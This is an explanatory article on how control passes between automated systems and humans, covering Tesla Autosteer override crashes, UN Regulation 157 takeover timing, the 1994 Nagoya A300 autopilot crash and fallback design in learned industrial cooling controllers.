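Five seconds is easily enough time for a car to drift out of its lane. A car travelling at 100 km/h and pointing one degree away from the lane's direction moves sideways at about half a metre per second. If its side is 0.8 metres from the lane marking, it crosses the line in less than two seconds. With the cruise control still on, the car doesn't slow down, so the driver has one less sign that something has changed.

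Ending speed control at the same time would provide that sign, but every deliberate steering correction would then slow the car, possibly with another vehicle close behind. Keeping the steering assistance available, or at least giving a clear warning when it stops, seems better.

In this investigation, NHTSA recorded no deaths in the 111 accidental override crashes and only one injury in the 55 it studied closely. The 211 frontal crashes caused 14 deaths.

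The figures don't show how often an accidental override leads to a crash, because nobody counted the accidental overrides that ended safely. Investigators had to infer from recorded data that the drivers hadn't meant to switch Autosteer off, and they relied mainly on Tesla's accounts, videos and logs for many of the later crashes. Some crashes are probably missing, because Tesla's remote reporting mostly captures those that set off airbags or similar devices, and only 18 percent of crashes reported to police in 2021 set off airbags.

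NHTSA attributed the override crashes to inattentive drivers combined with Autopilot's design. It also compared Autopilot with other manufacturers' Level 2 systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier". Autosteer resisted the driver's steering and then switched off, which NHTSA thought could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. The other systems it tested suspended lane centering while the driver steered and restored it automatically afterward.

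Tesla filed recall 23V838 in December 2023, covering about two million vehicles. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), which closed the investigation on April 25, 2024, describes a remedy meant to make warnings more effective and reduce confusion about which mode the car is in. These changes could help a driver notice that Autosteer has stopped, but they don't necessarily change what happens when the driver steers. In November 2024, IIHS still said drivers had to reactivate Autopilot after steering.

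On the day it closed the investigation, NHTSA opened a follow-up, Recall Query RQ24009, to assess whether the remedy worked.

### What owners say they would do

IIHS has some evidence for NHTSA's concern that resistance discourages drivers from steering. *Design intent gets lost in translation* (Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,260 owners who regularly used partial automation in Ford, General Motors, Nissan or Infiniti, and Tesla vehicles. Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist stay on while the driver adjusts the car's position within the lane, which the paper calls cooperative steering, whereas the General Motors and Tesla systems stop centering the car.

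The owners watched videos from the driver's seat of a vehicle made by the same manufacturer as their own. In one, the road was clear. In another, the car passed a pickup and trailer whose wheels were touching the lane line. In the most alarming video, the pickup and trailer weaved in and out of their lane before the car passed them. After each video, the owners said whether they would steer to one side of the lane and whether they would put their hands on the wheel.

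On the clear road, both groups gave similar answers about keeping their hands off the wheel. Owners with cooperative systems were 40 percent less likely than the others to say they would do so when passing the steady pickup, and 48 percent less likely with the weaving pickup. These differences are relative, so if 20 in 100 owners of the other systems said they would keep their hands off, a 40 percent difference would mean that 12 in 100 owners with cooperative systems said the same.

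Owners with cooperative systems were also more willing to steer to one side, by 36 percent on the clear road, 26 percent beside the steady pickup and 29 percent beside the weaving one.

The survey asked people what they would do and did not observe their driving. The owners also chose their own cars, so people who like to steer may have been more likely to buy a Ford or a Nissan. Hands-free capability is less likely to explain the result, because each group included one hands-free system and one that required hands on the wheel.

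Most owners in every group believed that their system was cooperative, even those whose system stopped when they steered, so it is less likely that they were applying what they knew about the design. Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, suggested that drivers may learn to avoid steering because repeatedly reactivating the system is annoying. That explanation fits Tesla's system better than General Motors', which can resume by itself.

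## Handing control back to the driver in automated lane keeping

Drivers using the assistance systems under Regulation 171 have to watch the road the whole time. An automated lane keeping system drives the car itself, and if national law allows it, the person behind the wheel may read email on the car's screen until the car signals them to take over. The driver can still override the system, but the harder handoff is now from the car to someone who may not have looked at the road for twenty minutes.

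*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) allows automated lane keeping systems to steer, brake and accelerate at up to 130 km/h, but only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* explains that cars with these systems that are approved for use in Great Britain should normally count in law as driving themselves, meaning that nobody needs to control or monitor them.

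### From the takeover demand to a standstill

The car begins the handoff with a takeover demand, officially a "transition demand". It shows the driver a picture of hands on a steering wheel and adds a sound, a vibration or both. It also shuts off email, films and any other non-driving activity on the car's own displays. The car keeps driving in the meantime. It is allowed to slow down, but normally not to stop unless something such as a blocked lane requires it.

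The car must escalate the demand within 4 seconds and include a warning the driver can feel. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a stop with the hazard lights flashing. The manoeuvre may usually begin no earlier than 10 seconds after the demand, but it may begin at once after a severe failure of the car or the system. The car normally aims to brake at no more than 4 m/s², and the driver can still take over while it slows.

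At 130 km/h a car travels 36.1 metres a second, so it covers 361 metres in 10 seconds. Braking from that speed at 4 m/s² takes another 36.1²/(2 × 4) = 163 metres.

| Time since the demand | What happens if the driver does nothing | Distance covered at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The car shows the demand and keeps driving | 0 m |
| 4 seconds at the latest | The warning escalates and the driver can feel it | 144 m |
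| 10 seconds at the earliest | The car starts to brake | 361 m |
| About 19 seconds | The car stands still | 524 m |

For an event the car knows about in advance, such as the driver's motorway exit, it must issue the takeover demand early enough to be able to stop before reaching that point. At a steady 130 km/h, that means at least 524 metres ahead.

A sudden obstacle leaves much less time. A system approved for 130 km/h must be able to detect objects at least 150 metres ahead, a distance the car covers in 4.2 seconds. If a stationary lorry came into view at that range, the car would, without braking, reach it at about the time the warning escalates. The regulation therefore requires the system to stop for stationary vehicles by itself at any operating speed. Braking at 5 m/s² from 130 km/h takes 130 metres, only 20 metres less than the minimum detection range.

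The driver is therefore a backup only for problems that leave the car able to drive safely for a while longer, such as roadworks, worsening weather or missing lane markings.

### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies. The mean takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, but averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent and more slowly when they were holding a device such as a phone.

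The low average partly reflects the design of the experiments, many of which gave drivers only a few seconds to avoid a hazard. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, instead asked 26 people in a simulator to take over when nothing was wrong. The median takeover time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers with nothing else to do and 6.1 seconds for drivers busy with another task. The fastest takeover took about 2 seconds and the slowest about 26.

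Ten seconds is therefore enough for a typical driver but not for everyone. Under Regulation 157, the slowest driver in that experiment would have sat in a stationary car for several seconds before responding. A stationary car is much better than a moving one with nobody in control, but it is still dangerous in a motorway lane. So a system that runs above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre, to reach the hard shoulder if there is one and the way is clear.

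The 10 seconds are a minimum, so a manufacturer could wait longer. Waiting 15 seconds would give slow drivers more time and prevent some unnecessary stops. But at 130 km/h, a car that has already reported a problem would travel another 181 metres in the extra 5 seconds, and the stop would come later for a driver who has lost consciousness.

Drivers also need time to steer well after taking the wheel. In a simulator study, *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues found that drivers took around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after the automation switched off. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 1.3 to 1.4 kilometres in that time. If the result holds on real roads, a driver who responds within 10 seconds may still steer poorly for half a minute after the system switches off. Changing the 10-second rule would not fix this, because the problem begins when the driver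 takes over.

Most of these measurements come from simulators, where a slow reaction hurts nobody and few participants have spent an hour with nothing to do. Drivers on real roads could take over more slowly because they have been idle longer, or faster because the danger is real.

### Checking that someone can take over

A takeover demand is useless if the driver is asleep or in the back seat. The car must issue one if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt. It must also check that the driver is able to respond, using at least two signs, such as blinking and deliberate head movements, each detected within the last 30 seconds. If either sign is missing, the car gives a distinctive warning, and if the driver doesn't respond within 15 seconds, it must issue a takeover demand.

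Suppose a driver travelling at 130 km/h loses consciousness just after the car has detected both signs. The car might take 30 seconds to detect the problem, warn for 15 seconds and then wait the minimum 10 seconds before braking. It would travel about 2 kilometres in those 55 seconds and another 163 metres while stopping. The car would still be driving itself throughout, which reduces the danger unless the driver has to take over for some other reason during the same minute.

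### Taking control by steering or braking

The steering override works much as it does in a car with lane-keeping assistance, but its threshold must include both a force and a duration, and must vary with criteria that include the driver's attention. Attention is a stricter test than availability. To count as attentive, the driver must be looking mainly at the road ahead or at the mirrors, or have their head turned mainly towards the driving task.

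The rule doesn't give figures for the force or the duration, or specify whether they should be higher or lower for an attentive driver. The manufacturer has to make these choices and justify them to the organisation that tests the car. A sensible design would make overriding easier for an attentive driver. For example, it might require 2 N·m for 0.3 seconds from a driver who is watching the road and 5 N·m for 0.6 seconds from one who isn't. A driver watching a film would then not switch off the system by resting an arm on the wheel with a torque of 2.7 N·m.

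This makes the override depend on a camera as well as a torque sensor. A driver who looks up from the film, sees danger and grabs the wheel may face the higher threshold until the camera registers the change. If that takes half a second, the car travels another 18 metres. Sunglasses or low sun could cause the same delay for a driver who has been watching the road.

The pedals work differently from those in a car with ordinary cruise control. Braking harder than the system overrides its speed control, but if the driver isn't holding the wheel, the system keeps steering and issues a takeover demand. Pressing the accelerator or using the indicator also triggers a demand if the input is strong enough to look deliberate. If touching the brake switched the whole system off, nobody would be steering when the driver's hands were off the wheel.

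### Switching off, and staying off

The driver can also switch the system off with the control that turned it on. The design must guard against switching it off by accident, for example by requiring a long press or a double press. It must also ensure that the driver is in control of the steering when the system switches off, which the manufacturer can do by putting the control on the steering wheel or by checking that the driver is holding the wheel.

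During a takeover demand, the driver can regain control by taking hold of the wheel, without pressing anything, provided the car confirms that the driver is attentive. A driver who takes hold of the wheel while still looking at a phone doesn't have authority over the steering unless they steer hard enough to override the system.

As under Regulation 171, once the system is off, the car may not automatically switch to another mode that continuously steers or controls speed. A driver who felt the wheel still moving might think the car was driving itself and go back to watching a film. Tesla crashes that followed accidental overrides show how dangerous a partly active system can be.

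As exceptions to the rule, emergency braking and stability control stay available, and the car may help with steering briefly, reducing that help gradually. The steering help could be useful in the first half-minute, when the drivers in the study by Merat and colleagues were still steering unsteadily.

The strictest lockout follows a minimum risk manoeuvre. The system switches off once the car has stopped, and the car may not move again without the driver's input. The driver can't reactivate the system until the next engine start, which resembles a latched interlock. Someone who has just missed 10 seconds of warnings may be ill or asleep, so it makes sense to require more than a button press. But restarting the engine takes only a moment and doesn't show that the driver is fit to continue.

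### When the car may overrule the driver

The regulation allows the system to reduce or suppress a driver's input on any control if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. The test for an imminent collision is the same as in Regulation 171. The system may also delay switching off during an emergency manoeuvre until the danger has passed.

The delay is easier to defend. If the car is braking hard behind a crashed lorry and the startled driver grabs the wheel, switching the system off immediately could release the brakes before the driver's foot reaches the pedal. The delay prevents this and should last only a few seconds.

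Suppressing the driver's steering is harder to justify, but the case for it is strong when the driver has just looked up. Suppose a warning sounds and the driver, with no time to check the mirror, steers left, where another car is overtaking. The system has been monitoring that lane continuously, because its sensors must cover the full width of the lanes on both sides. It may have detected a car that the driver hasn't seen, and there is no time to alert the driver.

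Blocking the driver's steering can be dangerous because the driver may have seen something the system missed. Suppose a ladder falls off a truck and the sensors don't detect it. The driver swerves towards a lane where another car is close behind. The system detects only the risk of hitting that car, so it blocks the steering and the driver hits the ladder. That may be the better outcome, but the system can't compare the two collisions if it hasn't detected the ladder. If it had, it would already have been braking, and the driver might not have needed to swerve.

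The system that drives the car and the system that evaluates the driver's input will usually share sensors, so one faulty sensor can affect both, as in a reactor whose controller and safety system share a thermometer. The evaluation is also much harder to check than a temperature limit, because it depends on predicting where the driver's steering will take the car and where every nearby vehicle will be.

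There is also a legal objection. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic required that "every driver shall at all times be able to control his vehicle". GlobalAutoRegs' *1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic* (2013) already records doubts about whether modern driver assistance was compatible with this requirement. The introduction to Regulation 157 says the driver can override the system "at any time", but the regulation's exception for dangerous inputs contradicts this. In May 2026 the United Kingdom proposed changing "override" to "deactivate" in the introduction, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026). That would be more accurate, though the car may delay deactivation too.

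A good compromise would be to reduce the effect of the driver's steering input without blocking it. A startled driver who jerks the wheel once would then move the car only slightly, while one who has seen a ladder in the road and keeps pulling could still steer around it. The regulation permits this but also permits full suppression. It also covers the brake pedal, where suppression seems much harder to defend because a driver who brakes hard has often seen a hazard ahead.

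The car must record every time it reduces or suppresses a driver's input, along with the software version and the time to within a second. The record must survive a crash. It doesn't have to include what the sensors detected, so investigators could tell that the car had overruled the driver but would need other data to judge whether the car was right to do so.

### The rules in late 2026

Regulation 157 has been in force since January 2021, and the United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties. It originally limited these systems to 60 km/h, and the version that allows 130 km/h took effect in January 2023. Later amendments have mostly been technical, and GlobalAutoRegs summaries of those adopted up to mid-2025 mention no change to the 4-second or 10-second limits. In September 2026 a UN working party approved another supplement, covering safety management and cars that drive themselves in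 several countries. It is due for a vote in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted broader rules, the first global ones for fully automated driving. They will take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The European Union, China, Japan and the United States, among others, support them, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The part that will become UN Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December. Under a United Nations notification dated 30 July 2026, countries have six months to object, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do.

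The new rules distinguish between systems that need a person to take over on request and systems that don't. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) explains that both kinds must aim to stop in a safe place when they leave the conditions they can handle. A system that relies on a person must verify that the person is ready before handing over control, according to *The UN GTR for ADS* by AUTOCRYPT, which sells automotive security products.

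The approach to approval also differs. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) describes rules that depend less on tests with a fixed pass mark than on monitoring after sale and a safety case, in which the manufacturer argues from evidence that the car is safe. This could suit handoffs, because the right waiting time depends on the car's speed, its sensors and what the driver is doing. But a regulator can easily check a fixed 10-second limit, whereas to assess a safety case it has to judge whether the manufacturer's takeover experiments resemble real driving.

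A proposed supplement described by GlobalAutoRegs would exempt lane-keeping systems approved under the new rules from Regulation 157, so manufacturers may be able to choose between the two regulations.

The ban on falling back to a less automated mode is also under discussion. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists a proposal that Germany and the United Kingdom made in December 2025, while experts were still drafting the new regulation, to permit a fallback from automated to assisted driving. Continued lane centering could steady the car while a driver gets used to steering again. But the wheel would keep moving by itself after the driver had become responsible for watching the road, so the car would have to make the change of mode very hard to miss.

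## The 1994 Nagoya crash, where an autopilot trimmed against the pilot

A driver must be able to override a lane-keeping system by pulling on the wheel with 50 newtons of force. In 1994, the autopilot of the Airbus A300-600R had two modes in which it stayed engaged however hard the pilot pushed the control column. On 26 April, a China Airlines crew approaching Nagoya, Japan, pushed against the autopilot in one of these modes for half a minute. The aircraft stalled and crashed near the end of the runway, killing 264 of the 271 people on board.

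The Japanese Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) reconstructs the flight from the aircraft's recorders. The investigators found no equipment failure that contributed to the crash, and the weather was good.

### From the go lever to the stall

The co-pilot was flying by hand with both autopilots off, while the captain monitored. The aircraft was descending normally along the glide path, a sloping radio beam that leads to the runway. At 20:14:05 local time, the co-pilot accidentally triggered the go lever, which commands a go-around, in which the aircraft abandons the landing, adds power and climbs away. The go lever sits just below the knob of the thrust lever, and a pilot triggers it by moving it in the same direction that the thrust lever moves to reduce power.

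| Local time | Altitude | Stabiliser angle (nose-up) | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20:14:05 | 1,070 ft | 5.3° | The co-pilot triggered the go lever |
| 20:14:18 | 1,040 ft | 5.3° | Someone engaged both autopilots |
| 20:14:37 | 880 ft | 12.3° | The stabiliser came close to its limit |
| 20:14:49 | 700 ft | 12.3° | The co-pilot disconnected the autopilots |
| 20:14:57 | 570 ft | 12.3° | Stall protection increased the thrust |
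| 20:15:03 | About 500 ft | 12.3° | The captain took over |
| 20:15:11 | 600 ft | 12.3° | The captain decided to go around |
| 20:15:31 | 1,730 ft | 7.4° | The aircraft, already stalled, began to fall |

The captain noticed the mistake within seconds and told the co-pilot to "disengage it", but the go-around mode stayed on. The Commission could not establish which pilot then engaged the autopilots. Whoever did may have hoped the autopilots would return the aircraft to the glide path. Instead, they began a go-around while the co-pilot, on the captain's instructions, pushed the control column forward to descend.

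The captain pointed out the go-around mode twice more. The crew probably tried the landing mode button, which could not cancel a go-around. They would first have had to change both the vertical and horizontal guidance modes, or else disconnect the autopilots.

Two seconds after disconnecting the autopilots, the co-pilot reported that he still could not push the nose down. The stall protection then added power because the wing was meeting the air at a steep angle, and a wing stalls, or loses lift, when that angle is too steep. But the A300's engines hang below the wing, so the extra thrust pushed the nose up further.

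The captain took over, held the column fully forward and briefly reduced the thrust. Eight seconds later he gave up on landing and applied full power. The nose rose to more than 52 degrees, and the speed fell from 137 knots to below 75 in about twenty seconds. The aircraft hit the ground at 20:15:45, 100 seconds after the co-pilot had triggered the lever.

### A fast surface and a stronger one

Two surfaces on the tail raise and lower the nose. The stabiliser is the whole horizontal tailplane, which tilts slowly. The elevators are flaps hinged to its rear edge, and they respond quickly to the control column. The tailplane, including the elevators, has about three times the area of the elevators alone, so moving the stabiliser one degree has much more effect than moving the elevators one degree.

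Pilots use the elevators for immediate corrections. For a lasting correction, they trim the aircraft by tilting the stabiliser until they no longer need to hold the column. An engaged autopilot trims automatically, partly to prevent a bump when it disconnects. This works well if the pilot and the autopilot are following the same path.

At Nagoya, the co-pilot's push overpowered the autopilot's control of the elevators but left its automatic trim running. The aircraft was not climbing as the go-around mode required, so the trim tilted the stabiliser nose-up by about 0.4 degrees a second. To keep descending, the co-pilot had to move the elevators from 3.5 to 8.5 degrees nose-down.

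For a while the two surfaces largely cancelled each other out, and the aircraft descended towards the glide path. The captain, who was probably looking out at the runway, could easily have thought the correction was working.

Like integral action in a tank controller, the trim corrected the effect of the pilot's push as if it were an error. Disconnecting the autopilots stopped the trim but left the stabiliser at 12.3 degrees. An engineer can reset a controller's running total instantly, but here the accumulated correction was the stabiliser's physical position, and someone had to move it back.

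The cockpit recorder picked up the sound of the trim switch three times while the autopilots were engaged. The co-pilot was probably trying to relieve the force on the column, but the switch had no effect. It would have disconnected the autopilot in most other modes, according to NTSB (1994), the US accident investigator. After taking over, the captain trimmed only in short bursts, bringing the stabiliser back to 10.9 degrees in about eight seconds. The Commission concluded that he did not know how far the stabiliser had moved.

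Airbus originally designed a sound to warn pilots whenever the stabiliser kept moving. The British aviation authority asked Airbus to reduce the sound during automatic landings, and Airbus removed it from all automatic flight. That left the pilots, in a dark cockpit, with a position indicator and two striped wheels beside them that turned with the stabiliser.

### Why pushing harder did not disconnect the autopilot

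In most modes, a force of 15 kilograms (about 150 newtons) on the column disconnected the autopilot, but Airbus had excluded go-arounds and the last part of an automatic landing. According to an *Aviation Week* article summarised in *Resume of the Final Report of the Aircraft Accident Investigation Committee* (Ladkin, 1996), the reason was that a pilot who knocked the column during an automatic landing in fog might disconnect the autopilot too close to the ground to recover. This is a good argument for the final seconds of a landing, but a weaker one for a go-around at 1,000 feet.

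Pilots could still move the elevators against the autopilot in these modes, using about 20 kilograms of force to lower the nose or 46 to raise it. Airbus provided this override as protection against a faulty autopilot. The flight manual explained that purpose but also warned that working against the autopilot could be hazardous because the trim would move the other way. The manual did not say when pilots should use the override, so the Commission thought they might read it as both recommending and prohibiting its use.

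A separate function let pilots help the autopilot with small inputs as it joined the glide path. The crew may have assumed from this that they could override the autopilot throughout the approach. The captain had also flown Boeing 747s and may have expected the Airbus to behave the same way.

### Three crews that recovered

Pilots had pushed against an engaged Airbus autopilot in at least three earlier incidents:

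- **March 1985, A300-600.** The crew apparently thought the autopilot was off and pushed the nose down while it was holding an altitude. The stabiliser moved to its nose-up limit and the nose rose to 24 degrees. The captain recovered by trimming manually, which also disconnected the autopilot.
- **January 1989, A300 at Helsinki.** The captain accidentally triggered the go levers at 860 feet, then pushed against the climb. The nose reached 35.5 degrees and the speed fell to 94 knots before the crew recovered by trimming manually.
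- **February 1991, A310 at Moscow.** The crew went around on instructions from air traffic control and pushed the column to make the climb gentler. The nose reached 88 degrees and the speed fell to 30 knots. The aircraft repeatedly stalled, dived and climbed again, reaching 11,755 feet on its fourth climb, before the crew regained control.

After the 1985 incident, Airbus developed the 15-kilogram disconnection, which the French authorities approved in March 1988. It would have helped the 1985 crew, but it did not cover the mode involved at Helsinki and Moscow.

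The Moscow incident also shows that disconnecting late can be dangerous. As the aircraft neared its selected altitude, the autopilot changed to a mode in which force from the pilots did disconnect it. The crew were still pushing, so it disconnected, but the stabiliser was already 12 degrees nose-up.

### A modification the airline did not consider urgent

In a service bulletin dated 24 June 1993, Airbus extended the force disconnection to go-arounds above 400 feet. The flight control computers' manufacturer could accept them for modification from September, but its Singapore workshop, which China Airlines used, did not start the work until December.

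Airbus classed the change as "Recommended", not "Mandatory". Its bulletin listed benefits for operations and passenger comfort, and did not mention the earlier incidents among its reasons. China Airlines judged the change not urgent and decided to modify each computer when it next needed repair, but none went for repair before the crash.

The plan would have been slow even with normal repairs. The airline had six of these aircraft, each with two computers, and six spare computers, for a total of 18. It had sent four computers for repair in 1991 and eight in 1992. At the higher rate, modifying all 18 would have taken more than two years, even if no computer failed twice.

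The Commission concluded that the modification would have disconnected the autopilots and prevented the dangerous trim. The forces in the manual support this, since the co-pilot needed about 20 kilograms to overpower the elevators and the modified autopilot would have disconnected at 15 kilograms above 400 feet. He was well above that height.

### Design, crew action and training

The Commission listed twelve unranked factors that caused the accident as a chain or in combination. They include the position of the go lever, the missing warning, the crew's decision to keep pushing, the captain's late takeover and both pilots' poor understanding of the autopilot. The Commission also blamed Airbus for not making the modification mandatory and the French authorities for not promptly ordering airlines to install it.

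The case against the crew is that they had several ways to recover. The captain knew the aircraft was in go-around mode, and letting it climb would have been safe. Each pilot also had a button on the control wheel to disconnect the autopilots. In comments printed with the report, France's accident investigation bureau argued that pilots learn early to disconnect automation they don't understand and to trim away a heavy force on the column. It also thought both pilots had time to notice and correct the problem.

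Taiwan's representative defended the timing of the captain's takeover. The captain could see the runway but could not feel the force on the column, and the co-pilot reported it late. Go-around thrust also raises the nose, so even the co-pilot could have mistaken the stabiliser's effect for the engines'. These points explain the delay, but the captain had seen the wrong mode on the display and did not check that the co-pilot had changed it.

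Training might have prevented the confusion. The co-pilot's instructor in France had marked a simulator exercise on misusing the autopilot in a go-around as completed. The French bureau took this as proof that the co-pilot knew the danger, but the Commission could not establish what the exercise had involved. The checklist for the captain's training in Thailand did not include the exercise.

The Thai simulator, which China Airlines also used for the co-pilot's periodic training, did not reproduce the override correctly. According to Taiwan's representative, the simulator's stabiliser moved with the pilot's push, whereas the aircraft's moved against it. The Commission could not determine whether this affected the accident.

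The case for a design fault rests largely on the earlier incidents. Four crews in nine years had pushed against an engaged autopilot without realising what the stabiliser was doing, and two had triggered a go-around by accident. The NTSB also compared the Airbus system with Boeing and Douglas autopilots, which pilots could disconnect in several ways at any altitude and in any mode.

The French bureau replied that investigators had attributed the 1989 and 1991 incidents to operational causes and had not asked for a change to the autopilot. It also pointed to special circumstances, including a captain who was ill at Helsinki and a Moscow crew used to older aircraft with at least four crew members. But if an ill or inexperienced pilot can cause the autopilot to trim against them by pushing on the column, the design needs to allow for that. The crew's mistakes at Nagoya were serious, but changing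 the autopilot was the more reliable remedy because it did not depend on a frightened pilot remembering an unusual mode.

### What the fix changed

On 17 August 1994, the French authorities ordered airlines to install the modification within 24 months. China Airlines finished by 7 September. The US order took effect in November and allowed 60 days.

The NTSB made three recommendations to the US Federal Aviation Administration in its letter of 31 August 1994. Pilots should receive immediate and recurrent training on the danger of pushing against the autopilot. A specified input from the pilot should disconnect the autopilot at any altitude and in any mode. The aircraft should also give a clear alert whenever the stabiliser moves, whether a pilot or the autopilot is trimming.

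The French bureau considered an additional alert unnecessary, partly because the modification would prevent the autopilot from causing this problem. Pilots could still cause it, however, and in September 1994 the pilot of an A310 approaching Paris Orly did so by trimming nose-up while pushing the column forward. The nose rose to 59 degrees and the aircraft stalled before the crew recovered at about 800 feet.

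The 1993 modification also left a gap below 400 feet, where the NTSB feared that the stabiliser could still reach its limit before landing. According to Ladkin, Airbus closed the gap in March 1996 by making the autopilot disconnect when the pilot pushed with 45 pounds of force or pulled with 100 (about 20 and 45 kilograms). Before the change, almost exactly the same forces overpowered the elevators but left the autopilot engaged, so the trim kept working against the pilot.

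## Learned controllers in cooling plants and chemical works

In the best-documented plants with learned controllers, whose rules come from training on data, ordinary control software takes over when the learned part stops. This kind of fallback is older than machine learning. At Nagoya, by contrast, the crew had to fly a badly out-of-trim aircraft when the co-pilot disconnected the autopilots.

### Setpoints from a supervising computer

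The textbook page *Supervisory Control* describes plants with two layers of control. An upper-layer computer uses a mathematical model of the process to calculate efficient setpoints, and lower-layer PID controllers keep the process at those setpoints. For example, a computer may change the temperature setpoint of a metal-tempering furnace on a timed schedule, while the furnace's own controller adjusts the heat. An operator can also enter the setpoint locally.

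If the computer crashes, the furnace's controller still has a thermometer and a setpoint, so it can keep the temperature steady. But the computer is no longer updating the setpoint, which may gradually become wrong. Plants therefore use a watchdog timer, which measures the time since the computer's last valid message. If that time passes a limit, the local controller drops to a simpler mode, a switch engineers call shedding.

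ABB's *Model predictive control technology demystified* describes a "heartbeat", a signal that shows an optimiser on an outside server is running. Other signals show which PID controllers will accept its setpoints and which have reached the limit of their output. The optimiser could keep sending a heartbeat while calculating setpoints from a stuck thermometer, so the plant also needs limits on the setpoints.

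### One shed, step by step

Yokogawa's *EJX930A User Manual* describes shedding in an instrument with a built-in PID controller. The controller stores the mode someone has requested (the target mode) and the mode it is using (the actual mode).

Suppose an optimiser sends the controller of a cooling plant a new chilled-water setpoint every five minutes. The operator's setpoint is 7°C, but the weather is mild, so the optimiser is sending 9°C to save electricity. The watchdog limit is 12 minutes, and the designer has set the controller to return to the operator's setpoint after a shed.

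| Time | Event | Target mode | Actual mode | Setpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The optimiser sends its last setpoint | Remote | Remote | 9°C |
| 14:03 | The network link fails | Remote | Remote | 9°C |
| 14:12 | The watchdog limit passes and the controller sheds | Remote | Automatic | 7°C |
| 14:30 | The link recovers and a new setpoint arrives | Remote | Remote | 9°C |

The last row assumes the "normal return" option, which leaves the target mode unchanged. With "no return", the target also changes to automatic, and the controller stays in automatic until someone selects remote again. HMS Networks' *E3 I/O Heartbeat Manual Reset* describes a similar lockout for modules that drive a plant's outputs.

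Automatic return is convenient after a brief network fault, but if the link kept failing, the setpoint would swing between 7 and 9°C. Requiring a manual reset would give someone a reason to investigate the failures.

The designer could also have kept the setpoint at 9°C after the shed to avoid a sudden change, but the water might then be too warm if the afternoon became hot. Returning to 7°C uses more electricity but is safer if that setpoint works in all weather. The PID controller keeps running throughout, so its integral doesn't need the correction that a return from manual requires.

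The watchdog limit can also be too short or too long. Four minutes would cause a shed between two normal messages, and the manual *PID Function Block* lists a timer set too low as a cause of unwanted shedding. An hour would leave an outdated setpoint in place for most of that hour.

Some supervising computers skip the PID calculation and set the valve position directly. In the same manual, the controller switches to manual mode if such a computer stops communicating, so the valve stays where it is until a person moves it. Yokogawa's instrument can also switch to automatic mode, which is better if the PID controller is tuned and has a suitable setpoint.

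Control Global's *A complex DCS quandary* (2024) describes how a controller's automatic switch to manual nearly destroyed a refinery heater. During a start-up, the fuel gas became richer and the measured temperature rose above its configured range. The controller treated the reading as unreliable, switched to manual without anyone noticing, and held its last output, which supplied enough fuel to keep the temperature rising.

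The setting that switches a loop to manual when a reading goes out of range is useful because a broken thermometer can read off the scale, and a controller that acted on that reading would cut the fuel unnecessarily. But a sensor can still be accurate beyond the configured range, and in many newer controllers an engineer has to tick a box called "use uncertain as good" to keep the loop in automatic. A switch to manual needs an alarm that staff will notice during a busy start-up.

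### Cooling Google's data centres

In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings for data centres. Operators checked the recommendations and applied them by hand, but told the developers that this took too much effort and supervision. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a later version that applies the settings itself.

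Every five minutes, the system collects readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect future energy use. The system rejects combinations that have a low confidence score or break the operators' safety limits, then sends the best remaining one from the cloud to the data centre. The local control system checks it against its own limits before applying it.

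Operators can leave AI mode at any time, and the on-site rules then take over. The AI system also hands over control automatically if it breaks a safety limit. Both transfers are gradual by design, to avoid sudden changes in the cooling.

Google reported average energy savings of about 30 percent, up from 12 percent when direct control began nine months earlier. The savings are measured against the data centres' performance before AI control, so other changes over the same period may explain part of the improvement. Gamble and Gao chose a narrow operating range, giving up some savings for safety and reliability.

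*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count the Google system as confirmed reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns which ones earn a higher score. The distinction matters little for the handoff, because the local rules can take over however the networks learned.

### Two commercial cooling plants

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a related system, BCOOLER, in much more detail. DeepMind and Google tested it with Trane, a building-management company, on a university campus and in a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Each site already had fixed rules for switching equipment on and off and choosing setpoints.

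BCOOLER had 12 settings to choose every five minutes, including water temperatures and the number of pumps to run. It considered up to 100,000 combinations at a time, all of which satisfied 59 limits on the settings. Ten neural networks then predicted each combination's energy use and its effect on 24 measurements that also had limits. BCOOLER kept a combination only if, for each measurement with an upper limit,

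average prediction + spread of the predictions ≤ limit

BCOOLER adds the spread, which is the standard deviation of the ten networks' predictions, to their average, so the safety margin widens as the predictions differ more. Suppose the water must not exceed 45°F (about 7°C). If the networks predict 44°F on average with a spread of 0.5°F, the total is 44.5°F and the combination passes. With a spread of 1.5°F, the total is 45.5°F and BCOOLER rejects it.

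BCOOLER could guarantee that it met the 59 limits on settings because it chose the settings itself. Meeting the other 24 limits depended on its predictions being right. The building-management system also checked each action and could change it before passing it to the equipment.

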